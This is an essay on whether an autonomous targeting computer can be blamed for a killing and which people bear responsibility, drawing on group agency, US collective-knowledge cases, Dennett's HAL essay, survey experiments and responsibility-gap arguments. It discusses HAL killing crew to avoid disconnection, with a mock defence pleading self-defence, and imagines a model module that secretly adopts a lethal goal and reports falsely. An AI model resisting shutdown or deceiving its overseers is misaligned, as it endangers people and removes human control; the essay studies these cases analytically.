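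The arithmetic shows that a whole system can reach the opposite result from its parts, which removes one reason for insisting that any intention must belong to a part. It doesn't prove that the whole is an agent, because it requires only yes-or-no outputs and would work equally well for three smoke alarms and three heat detectors wired to a sprinkler.

### Computers and companies

List thinks that some groups really are agents. An agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. He argues that we can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. When we can't explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because calling them an agent explains nothing. Strikers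 don't qualify either, even though they cooperate, since each worker can remain a separate agent.

List then compares such groups with AI systems. Both are agents distinct from any individual human, and he suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he had already argued that an organised group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. In the later paper, he extends the point to machines with enough autonomy, whose responsibility need not reduce to that of their designers, owners and operators.

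List's test gives different results for different versions of the computer that shoots Jones. If the program only compares a face with a list and fires, an engineer can explain the shot completely by describing the parts, and need not mention what the whole system wanted. List says that some weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. If the computer loses Jones, searches two streets, gives up on the gate, tries the garage and shoots him there, its behavior is much harder to explain without saying that it was pursuing Jones. An engineer with unlimited patience might still explain it by describing the parts, but might also be able to explain Smith's behavior by describing his neurons.

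Two comparisons are easy to confuse here. List compares the members of a group with the people who make and run a machine, while the voting example compares the members with the machine's own modules. The second comparison is closer. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes at the time, and the computer's judgement depends on its modules in the same way. It doesn't depend on its designers in that way, since they could all be dead by then. List accepts that people merely cause an AI system to be as it is, while members make up their group. He also grants that there is no formal result for machines and their makers like the one for groups and members, but he thinks none is needed. The result answered the worry that a group is nothing more than its members, but nobody thinks that a computer is made of its programmers.

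Gudmunsen, who relies on the comparison with companies to credit machines with intentional states, thinks the case is easier to make for machines. One can ask where a company makes its central decision, and whether its committees depend on one another enough to share a single belief. But an engineer can usually point to a machine's memory and circuits.

The comparison gives less support for moral agency. Gudmunsen imagines a union, United Employees, that protects workers who have not joined it because it thinks treating them differently would be wrong. The union can respond to that reason only because some member was moved by it and raised it at a meeting. A union of psychopaths could have the same rulebook and voting procedure and never consider the point. Gudmunsen says artificial systems are like the group of psychopaths. None of the modules that voted on Jones can notice that killing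 him might be wrong, so their vote cannot pass that concern on to the whole system. Gudmunsen allows that a machine might one day have that capacity without depending on people for it.

List considers a similar worry and answers that what counts is whether the organisation as a whole can respond, by whatever means, when someone challenges it with moral reasons. That seems right in principle, but it helps little with Jones's computer unless somebody can show that the computer does respond to such challenges.

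Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, applies the worry about covert manipulation by a designer to machines in general. Companies are also designed, by their founders, so they would seem to have the same excuse. Courtenage thinks they don't, because they draw on the free choices of their human members. Jones's computer has only modules, which came from the same designers. Courtenage allows one exception, for a machine designed loosely enough to be free and therefore responsible.

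*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, finds a practical difference between companies and AI systems. When a company does harm, we can look to its members, some of whom are more answerable than others because of the positions they hold. An AI system has no such members, and if it keeps changing after its sale, nobody controls it the way a board controls a company.

These objections accept that groups can be agents, but not everyone does. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals align their intentions, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist. If they don't, the comparison with companies can't support the case for the whole computer. The judge could still compare the computer with Smith, who is also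 made of parts that know very little.

### What a bank knows

American courts have had to decide whether an organization can know something that no part of it knows. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

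The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead ignorance because no single employee had put it all together.

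The judge did not tell the jury to add up intentions in the same way. To find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, the jury needed either one employee who had wilfully failed to file a report, or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's duties. There was some evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet only the bank was convicted, while the head teller, a colleague and McDonough were acquitted of aiding the offence.

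In Jones's case, the doctrine would let a judge combine the sensor program's record of a face at the gate with the list's record of whose face it is, and conclude that the computer knew Jones was at the gate. But the judge could not use it to assemble an intention to kill from parts that had no such aim, so he would have to find the target representation somewhere in the system.

Unlike the philosophy of action, the doctrine also counts knowledge that nobody ever connected. Suppose one file in the computer records that children sleep in the building, but the software that plans the strike never reads that file. By the bank's standard, the computer knew about the children. But the record played no part in the choice to fire, so deleting it before a replay would not change the choice. The legal rule makes sense for a bank because a bank has a duty to connect what its employees know, and punishment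 gives it a reason to do so. In the computer's case, it was the engineers who could have connected the file to the planning software.

Later courts have disagreed about whether to add employees' knowledge together. The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, considered a contractor that had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission impartial advice while also working for companies with an interest in the subject. Under the statute, the contractor had to know that it was breaking its contract and that its compliance mattered to the government's decision to pay. If one employee knew the first fact and another knew the second, combining their knowledge would produce a fraud that nobody had committed. The court held that the statute does not allow this. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), a law firm's note on the case, quotes the objection to "piecing together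 scraps of innocent knowledge". FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp., No. 09-5385* (2010) reports that the court thought the other evidence could have supported a verdict against the contractor, but vacated the judgment because of the jury instruction on collective knowledge.

The doctrine has survived in criminal cases. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016), a jury relied on corporate collective knowledge when it convicted the utility company PG&E of five violations of the Pipeline Safety Act after a 2010 pipeline explosion near San Francisco. So a lawyer could cite American authority, at least under some statutes, for combining the knowledge of a whole's parts, but would find it much harder to cite authority for combining innocent mental states into a guilty one.

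### Where the system ends

The argument that no part has all three states can lead a judge to hold a larger system responsible than Powers wanted. Suppose the computer finds Jones and aims the weapon, but the decision that Jones should die exists only in the mind of a commander, who presses a button for each shot. The computer then lacks the target representation. The smallest system that has all three states is the computer together with the commander, so the same reasoning would make the pair the killer. If the commander is following a policy, that system might include the whole army.

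To stop this, the judge can ask which states were still needed when the weapon fired. If the commander typed Jones's name on Monday and died on Tuesday, and the computer killed Jones on Wednesday, the commander's mind did not help choose the moment or guide the shot. He is a cause of the killing, and might have been guilty of it had he lived, but the computer was the system that carried it out. If the shot required his approval on Wednesday, he was part of that system. The difference can be small in practice, because an operator who approves two hundred shots an hour without looking at the screen is part of the system but contributes little more than a switch would.

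A network of machines raises the same problem without the people. Say one drone finds Jones, a server holds the list and a second drone fires. Whether this is one agent or three depends on how they work together, not on how far apart they are. An investigator could run some simulations:

- He removes Jones from the server's list during the strike, as in the test of a single weapon, and sees whether the second drone turns back.
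- He makes the two drones disagree about which man is Jones. In a single agent, something should settle the disagreement before the shot.
- He destroys the first drone. If another takes over the search with what the first had learned, the search belonged to the network.

A network that fails all three looks more like List's strikers. Each machine may contribute to Jones's death, and the judge would have to examine each separately. He may well find that none of them had a reason for killing Jones, only for passing on coordinates.

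Including people in the system changes its moral abilities. On Gudmunsen's account, the computer alone can't respond to the thought that killing Jones is wrong, but a computer with an attentive operator can, through the operator. That makes the mixed system a better candidate for blame than the machine. In July 2025, at the University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy at all. It would be bad if the operator could use the answer to escape blame. Holding the bank guilty settled nothing about its tellers, whom the jury had to consider one by one. Likewise, calling the operator part of a larger agent doesn't settle what he did himself or what his commanders are liable for.

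A judge will probably do best to name the smallest system whose linked states produced the shot, and to say which people, if any, were part of it. That system may be smaller than the computer. For example, the module that identifies faces might itself be a capable language model that has somehow acquired the goal of Jones's death and falsely reports his face as that of a man on the list. The rest of the computer then works properly but fires at the wrong person. Here a part does have all three states, with its false report in place of the command. It uses the weapon much as a lying informer might use an honest soldier, and naming the whole computer as the agent would conceal this.

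### When the sensor is to blame

Most faulty components are unlike that module. Suppose a cracked lens shifts the image, so the computer places Jones where Brown is standing and the weapon kills Brown. People will blame the camera, and in one sense they will be right, because the weapon doesn't fire at Brown when the event is replayed with a sound lens. From this finding, the owners learn what to replace and the judge learns whose maintenance records to read.

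The camera is still to blame only as a cause, as ice is for a skid. It had no aims concerning Brown or anyone else, and no control over the weapon. It broke no norm that applied to it, because "a lens ought not to crack" expresses what we want from lenses and puts no obligation on them. Similarly, if Smith shoots the wrong man because of a cataract, we can blame the cataract as a cause of the mistake, but not morally. We might blame Smith morally if he knew his sight was failing and fired anyway.

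The same question arises for the computer. Perhaps two other cameras showed Jones across the street, and the software ignored them. The cracked lens would then explain why one reading was wrong, but not why that reading was enough to kill a man. The investigator has to examine how the system combined its readings, and then who decided that it should combine them that way. List mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because an O-ring seal failed in unusually cold weather. Engineers could identify the part that failed, but NASA had also failed to identify the danger in its risk assessment, which was a failure of the organisation rather than the seal.

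## Judging whether the computer can be blamed

Suppose the judge has found that the whole computer killed Jones, that it fired to bring about his death, and that the intention was its own. The computer is then a moral agent by Powers's definition. But a dog that bites a child to get its bone back also seems to act for its own reasons and to cause harm that matters. So does a two-year-old who hits his sister with a toy train because he wants her chair. People may scold the dog and the boy, but hardly anyone thinks either deserves blame the way Smith does.

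Powers presumably didn't mean to include the boy, because he doesn't count small children as moral agents. He also says that agents act "after deliberating or through practical reason", and the boy did neither. But a program that fires whenever a face matches a list doesn't deliberate either, so if deliberation is part of the definition, the simplest version of Jones's computer is not a moral agent after all.

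### Three grades of action

Hauser, who argued that robots really act, ends by distinguishing three grades of action. Every action in a higher grade also belongs to the grades below it.

| Grade | Who or what can reach it | A death at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mere action | Anything that causes something, such as wind uprooting a tree | The wind blows a tree onto Jones |
| Voluntary action | Animals, small children and, in Hauser's view, robots | The weapon follows Jones and fires |
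| Deliberate action | Mentally competent adults who plan what they do | Smith decides on Monday to kill Jones and does it on Tuesday |

Hauser attaches causal responsibility to the lowest grade and full legal and moral responsibility to the highest. He assumes without argument that people sometimes act deliberately and that computers never do. He aims to show that a computer can have some mental properties without acting deliberately, since animals and children have such properties without acting deliberately.

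The top grade is a poor guide to blame, because Hauser excludes from it adults who act "in the heat of passion". If Smith loses his temper in an argument and kills Jones on the spot, most people will still blame him, though perhaps less than if he had planned it. A computer might search for Jones for a week, compare three routes and wait until he is alone. That is more planning than many murderers do, but planning alone isn't enough for blame.

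The words "mentally competent" matter more. Even in a rage, Smith had what Hart calls capacity-responsibility, because he could understand that killing is forbidden, reason about it and control himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when someone lacks the relevant capacities, it may be nonsense even to ask whether they are responsible. Courts don't try dogs, for example. The judge should therefore consider what the computer could understand and control, rather than how long it spent preparing the shot.

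### What a guilty mind requires

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL runs a spaceship. After two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them, Frank Poole, and three others who are hibernating. The survivor, Dave, then disconnects HAL. Dennett uses this story in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), an essay from the 1990s republished online, to ask what a machine would need before we could convict it.

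Dennett starts with mens rea, or a guilty mind. The dictionary definition he quotes allows three kinds of culpable state: purpose, belief and negligence. None requires emotion. A cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty for feeling nothing, and Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could easily have a guilty mind. He also thinks many existing programs have purposes and beliefs of a sort. Jones's computer goes some way toward meeting the definition, since its target entry resembles a purpose and its location representation resembles a belief.

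It is hard to see how a machine without a mind could be negligent, even though the definition treats negligence as a nonmental state. Uber's car, for example, drove on towards Elaine Herzberg without aiming to hit her. Negligence doesn't require such an aim, but someone is negligent only if he fails to take the care he ought to take, and a car that cannot understand a duty does not seem able to have one.

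Dennett's main example of a machine with purposes is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He credits Deep Blue rather than its designers, because they didn't find the winning moves. At one point, with Kasparov attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to take a stray pawn, which Murray Campbell, one of the designers, would never have dared to consider.

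Even if Deep Blue can deserve credit, Dennett thinks nothing it does could be a misdeed, because it can only play chess and cannot even consider cheating. We could blame a human grandmaster for winning if he had a duty to lose on purpose, perhaps to save a life, but Deep Blue cannot represent such a duty.

Powers's definition is based on whom an action harms and leaves out what the machine was able to take into account. Dennett considers both. The targeting computer's actions have effects far beyond a chessboard, but it may be as unable to consider that Jones has children as Deep Blue is to consider losing a game out of kindness.

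### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett argues that to act responsibly in the wider world, Deep Blue would need much richer perception and a way to monitor its own thinking. It would have to become a "higher-order intentional system", with beliefs about its own beliefs, desires about its own desires, and so on. He calls this a precondition for moral responsibility. Smith can want Jones dead but also wish he didn't want this, so he can resist the desire or seek help. An agent with only the first desire lacks this basis for restraint.

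Some self-monitoring is too simple to count. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers built this in as a fixed policy. It can't notice, criticise and change a habit in its own play. By contrast, HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a fault before, which means it recognises the novelty as well as responding to it.

The investigator could look for something similar in Jones's computer. Software that gives a camera's data less weight after a mistake has at least a crude belief about the reliability of its own beliefs. A goal that the computer can question is harder to find. To test for one, the investigator could tell a copy of the system, before it fires, that the analysts confused Jones the baker with Jones the arms dealer. If the copy only updates its estimate of where each man is, it has revised a belief. If it suspends the goal of killing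 Jones and asks who authorised it, it has treated the goal as possibly wrong.

When Dennett wrote, a chess computer could not produce an account of its own play. A language model can now produce a long account of its reasons, but that account may be false, so it is weaker evidence than a change in what the model targets.

Being able to represent one's own states also makes deceit possible. When HAL tells Dave that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, it might be sincere or trying to save itself. Dennett thinks only something that could say this insincerely could mean it. He adds that a moral agent needs some knowledge of human life and some empathy, though not much, since we don't excuse male chauvinists on the grounds that they fail to imagine what life is like for women.

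### The case for the defence

Dennett doesn't pronounce HAL guilty or innocent. He considers the excuses that we accept from people, and then imagines himself as HAL's lawyer.

**Insanity.** A blown fuse, the stress of the mission or a chip damaged by cosmic rays might have given HAL something like an emotional disorder. Dennett thinks this should reduce HAL's responsibility, as it would a person's. The closest parallel in the Jones case is the electrical surge that writes his name into the target list. The computer then has a much better excuse than if it had added the name after weighing the evidence.

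**Brainwashing.** Training can make people more responsible, as education does, or less, as indoctrination does. For Dennett, the difference is whether they can still think for themselves, meaning that new evidence and arguments can still change their minds. Brainwashing would be an excuse for a network trained on a million simulated shootings to fire at Jones no matter what it learns about him. The more rigidly the makers built it to kill him, the less we could blame the network, which seems right because they left it no way to do anything else.

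An agent acts under duress when it is rational but faces an overwhelming reason to do harm, as in self-defence. Dennett argues that Dave's plan was assault rather than murder, because it would leave HAL unconscious without destroying its memory. But HAL may not have known that anyone could wake it again, and Dennett suggests blaming its trainers for not explaining this. If HAL expected something like death, it might have had grounds for self-defence.

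Dennett also suggests telling the jury that HAL may have thought the mission would fail without it. Anyone who valued the mission above everything else would face the same dilemma.

Self-defence is a more persuasive excuse for killing Poole than for killing the three crewmen, who were asleep. The appeal to the mission is weaker, because Smith could equally say that killing Jones served the cause he valued most, and we would still blame him. But even a bad excuse makes sense only for an agent that we might otherwise blame, so it makes no sense to plead self-defence for a landmine. If Jones's computer is more like a landmine than like HAL, a judge who excuses it wrongly assumes that it could be blamed.

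### Whether blame requires consciousness

HAL can't settle whether an unconscious machine could deserve blame, because Dennett treats it as conscious. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma argues that moral agency probably requires consciousness. He starts from two widely accepted conditions, which are that moral agents choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves four abilities:

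- having moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it
- noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that a loaded gun is pointing at someone's head
- applying the principle correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person

A program that matches faces to a list has none of these abilities. A language model controlling the weapon might pass a written test of all four, so whether it can be blamed could depend on Himma's further claim that these abilities require consciousness. He argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

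Whether Himma is right depends partly on what blame is. Stuart and Kneer (2021) describe several accounts in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. On a "cognitive" account, to blame someone is to judge that they showed ill will or deserve a poor moral grade, which one can do calmly. On an emotional account, blame typically involves resentment or indignation. On Fricker's functional account, blame mainly aims to make the wrongdoer feel sorry, so blaming something that feels nothing is futile. But on the cognitive account, the machine only has to have shown ill will, and Himma would need to explain why ill will requires feeling.

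The cold-blooded murderer is also a problem for Himma, because we blame such a murderer even if he can't feel shame. Himma could reply that the murderer is still conscious and can suffer in other ways. That may be true, but it would mean that blame doesn't require the capacity for shame.

The philosopher Levy, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, offers a better reason. He argues that someone can have a moral code without understanding what it means to harm or distress another person, and that such a person is less than a full moral agent. A computer that has never felt anything is arguably in this position. It might give Jones's death a value of −8 and hold fire whenever the benefits are too small, without understanding why dying is bad. The rule would be a good one, but the computer would be following it much as Searle's clerk follows the rulebook.

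It isn't clear how much conscious experience this understanding would require. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that burning someone is cruel, partly because they have felt fear and grief. But they are conscious, so their case shows only that the understanding doesn't depend on having felt physical pain.

### Replies to the consciousness condition

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the problem by defining moral agents without reference to minds. They describe a system at a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of its features. At that level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. A weapon that learns could meet these conditions, but one with a fixed firing rule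 would not be an agent because it can't change its rules.

This shows that one can define "moral agent" without mentioning consciousness, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to blame the computer. Powers says Floridi and his co-authors hold that such agents need neither intentional states nor responsibility. We might still have practical reasons to shut the machine down, as we do with a dangerous lift.

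Powers replies that the states that cause the harm don't depend on consciousness. Even if their content doesn't depend on it, this reply addresses only whether the computer could have a reason for killing Jones. Himma could accept that the computer had a reason and still deny that it deserves blame.

Another reply is that we can't check for consciousness, so it can't be a condition for blame. When an interviewer asks Dave whether HAL has real feelings, he says nobody can truthfully answer. We can't observe other people's experiences either, but we still blame them.

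A condition for blame can matter even when we can't tell whether someone meets it. We may never find out whether Smith knew that Jones was behind the curtain when he fired through it, but his guilt still depends on whether he knew. Likewise, our inability to detect consciousness in the computer doesn't show that it has none, or that consciousness is irrelevant. If a court can't settle the doubt about what Smith knew, it should acquit him of murder. For the same reason, a judge who accepts the consciousness condition should decline to blame the computer, without declaring that it isn't conscious.

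### Punishing something that cannot suffer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from what punishment requires, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains. He argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. Punishment requires suffering, which he thinks machines can't experience. We could frustrate a robot's desires by locking it up or destroying it, but Sparrow doesn't think this would amount to suffering. The suffering would have to be so morally compelling that, if we later learned the robot was innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it.

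Sparrow adds that building a weapon that could suffer in this way would defeat its purpose. Armies want such weapons so that they can fight without risking soldiers, but they would then be risking other beings whose suffering matters.

The Gradient essay replies that a machine could deserve blame and a kind of punishment without being able to suffer. It imagines a robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that serves some of the functions of human guilt without the pain. The robot would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would make it revise how it evaluates future actions. It would respond to criticism and could tell people that it was changing. The essay concludes that such a robot would deserve blame for wrongs within its area of work, such as combat.

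The essay accepts that real punishment must involve harm, so it uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. It argues that anyone who defends ordinary punishment because it deters, restores trust, condemns the act and teaches the offender has the same reasons to punish* robots. Human offenders may need to feel the pain of guilt to improve, but it would be an advantage if a robot could improve without pain.

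If the weapon that killed Jones has machine guilt and the court disables it, it might afterwards be more careful about whom it fires at. But by the essay's own account, engineers could design the weapon to revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. It could then learn from a message anything it would learn from punishment*. If the court destroys the weapon, it can't learn anything, though other machines might.

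A system can respond to correction without deserving blame. A spam filter changes when users mark its mistakes, but nobody blames it. The essay's robot also represents its mistakes as wrongs and can acknowledge them to others, which may be enough on a cognitive account of blame. A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, will disagree. The essay is too quick to dismiss the wish to hurt wrongdoers as sadistic, because a retributivist can believe that Smith deserves prison without enjoying the thought of him there.

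### Whether people are tempted to blame machines

Powers predicted that we would be "tempted" to treat Jones's computer as a moral agent. Sparrow, by contrast, wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Researchers have tested these claims by describing a harm to volunteers and varying who or what causes it.

Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States and kept the answers of 513. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half the versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill. In the rest, rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody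 suffered.

Participants then rated four things from 1 to 7. The table gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors.

| Rating | Human, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.189 | 0.018 |
| How much blame Jarvis deserves | 0.038 | 0.219 | 0.002 (not significant) |
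| "Jarvis knew" | Not significant | 0.574 | Not significant |
| "Jarvis wanted to pollute" | Not significant | 0.132 | Not significant |

Whether Jarvis knew of the danger affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a robot. The robot got somewhat less blame than the human or the company in most versions, but its average rating was still above the midpoint when it knew of the danger.

Stuart and Kneer also asked whether people meant these descriptions literally. Participants rated how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew", knew in quotation marks, "had information" or "was aware". They didn't prefer the weaker wordings for the robot any more than for the human, so Stuart and Kneer conclude that they literally attributed knowledge to it. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the story had already stated that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may just have been reading carefully.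 The story didn't mention what Jarvis wanted, and average ratings of its desire stayed below the midpoint even when Jarvis knew.

Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. If the effect is real, a jury might blame Jones's computer more for a near miss than for killing him. But only 181 participants read about the robot, spread over four versions of the story. The difference in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it didn't, so another experiment should confirm the effect before anyone relies on it.

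### The bombing of surrendering soldiers

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, used a case much closer to the killing of Jones, adapted from Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The analysis included 307 of the 398 people recruited in the United States, Japan and Germany.

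Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human. The table gives these differences as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

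| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated above AI pilot | General rated higher if the pilot was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants' average rating of the AI pilot's moral responsibility was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and didn't differ significantly from it in Japan. These results fit poorly with Sparrow's prediction in all three countries. Participants might have confused moral with causal responsibility, but Kneer and Christen think this unlikely, because they asked about causal responsibility separately and first, and the average ratings for the two differed.

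The researchers point out that they tested only one scenario, in three rich, industrialised democracies. Other work gives mixed results. Stuart and Kneer report that in several experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. In other studies, people found AI systems less at fault than humans.

People also react this way to a machine in front of them. The Gradient essay describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players they had lost. 65% of them held it at least somewhat accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, though most players thought it was acting by itself.

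### From temptation to desert

Powers was right that people are tempted to blame the computer, at least when they accept that it decides for itself. The farming and bombing stories both presented this as fact, which suits his example, since he makes a similar assumption there. But a real jury would hear engineers argue about whether the computer decided anything, and might be much less willing to blame it after seeing the firing rule.

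The ratings can't show that the computer deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer think people are mistaken to attribute minds to machines, because no machine has a mind yet. Powers could reply that a future computer might have one, and no survey could settle that disagreement. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* raises a similar doubt about inferring what is right from what people want. People may be born with a desire to find and punish a culprit whenever they see harm, but this doesn't show that retribution is the correct theory of punishment, much less that a machine is a suitable culprit.

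The findings bear on Himma's claim that accountability applies sensibly only to conscious beings. According to The Gradient, psychologists have found that people generally see robots as able to think and act but not to feel, and that their judgements of who deserves punishment correlate closely with the ability to act. If so, many people are willing to hold something responsible without thinking that it feels anything. They may be confused, but their willingness makes it harder to argue that the ordinary concept of accountability rules this out. A better test would be to ask the same participants whether the AI pilot felt anything, and then whether they still blamed it. Neither Stuart and Kneer nor Kneer and Christen did this.

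The temptation to blame the computer also matters because it can reduce the blame placed on people. Stuart and Kneer cite earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. In the bombing experiment, participants assigned the pilot and general together about the same average responsibility whether or not the pilot was human. A lawyer for the company that built Jones's computer would therefore have good reason to call it "he", describe its decisions in detail and let the jury grow angry with it.

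## Assigning responsibility to the people involved

A judge who declines to blame the computer must still decide which people are responsible for Jones's death. The three representations and the firing rule are the best places to start, because each is usually the work of different people.

| State | People to look for | What to ask them | What might excuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Those who maintained the sensors or labelled the photographs of Jones | How often does the system take another man for Jones? | Reasonable tests would have missed the error |
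| Target | The analyst who proposed Jones and the commander who approved him | Why Jones, and who checked? | Good evidence and a lawful ground for the attack |
| Firing rule | The programmers who wrote it and the officials who accepted it | Why can the system fire without asking anyone? | The users switched off a safeguard |
| Command | The operator who approved the shot, or whoever switched the system on | What could you see, and how long did you have to stop it? | No realistic chance to intervene |

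In the wrong-name variant, the clerk who typed "Jones" for "Johns" was careless. If the commander had no right to kill Johns, English and American courts would generally treat him as Jones's murderer, because they transfer his intention to kill from Johns to Jones. If killing Johns would have been lawful in war, the commander's guilt depends more on how carefully he checked the list.

Tracing works less well for a trained guard system that singles out Jones by itself. Nobody put him on a list or wrote code that mentions him. An investigator can still find the people who trained the system, tested it and switched it on, but they may all truthfully say that they never expected it to shoot him.

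### Sparrow's three suspects

Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when neither the machine nor any person can fairly be held responsible for a harm like this. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), the international lawyer Paola Gaeta credits Andreas Matthias with first drawing attention to the problem in 2004. Matthias noticed that machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings are bound to make mistakes while they operate. We must then either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

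Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He starts from the just war premise that soldiers may kill only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He then considers three candidates for responsibility in his example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers.

The designers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the system really is autonomous, it will also make choices that the designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft, but the more autonomous it is, the less his orders determine what it attacks, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold him responsible. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible,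 because it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do but have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control.

Sparrow doesn't conclude that everyone should go free. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

His argument doesn't help the commander who typed Jones's name, since that order did determine whom the weapon attacked. It is more plausible for the guard system, but even there the designers' defence weakens the commander's. If they told him that the system sometimes shoots people whom nobody has listed, then he knowingly risked the lives of people like Jones when he switched it on, even though he didn't order Jones's death. We often blame people for taking such risks, as we would blame someone who let a tiger loose in a market without choosing whom it bit.

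Sparrow could reply that blame for taking a risk is not the same as blame for a killing. The commander would have been just as reckless if the system had guarded the building for a year without hurting anyone. I think this is the best version of the argument for a responsibility gap. Somebody is usually to blame for something, but what he did wrong may seem too minor compared with a man's death.

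### Acting together, using and sharing

Johnson expects to find people behind every such death because, she argues, three kinds of intentionality are at work when a computer system behaves: the designer's, the artifact's and the user's. The designer makes the system respond to certain inputs in certain ways, the user supplies an input for some purpose, and the system turns that input into a response. In Jones's case, a programmer made the computer fire at listed people and a commander supplied the name. It would be a mistake to ask what the computer did apart from both of them.

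In "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015), Johnson adds that complicated machines don't create a responsibility gap by themselves. People decide whether to put a machine into service without settling who will answer for it. This point is useful to future weapons buyers, who can settle the question beforehand. It helps a judge less when a buyer has already failed to do so, though the judge can blame the buyer for that failure.

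Sven Nyholm suggests that robots act under human supervision, so we should think of people and robots as collaborators and look to theories of responsibility for acting together. Sebastian Köhler, in "Instrumental Robots" (2020), accepts that robots can be agents under supervision but denies that this makes them collaborators. He thinks people use robots as instruments, and that they can do so even if the robots are agents. If Smith sets a dog on Jones, the dog sees Jones, chases him and chooses where to bite, and may even have reasons for biting. Smith is still responsible for the attack because he used the dog to carry it out.

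Köhler's view fits Powers's example well because it lets the computer have intentional states of its own without making it anyone's partner. The difficulty is that people use instruments for particular purposes. The commander used the computer to kill Jones, but the company used its guard system to protect a building. Jones's death was not part of the company's purpose, so the judge must again ask what risks the company took.

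Neither view settles who is responsible when fifty people each did a little. Seumas Miller treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which each person who knowingly contributes to a shared goal is individually responsible for the result, together with the others. The analyst is therefore responsible even though he only proposed a name, and so is the programmer, even though the rule needed a name before it could hurt anybody. This is stricter than blaming "the army", which might leave no individual soldier responsible. But it doesn't make everyone in the causal history responsible. A programmer who wrote face-matching software for unlocking phones, and never knew that an arms company had bought it, does not share the goal of killing Jones.

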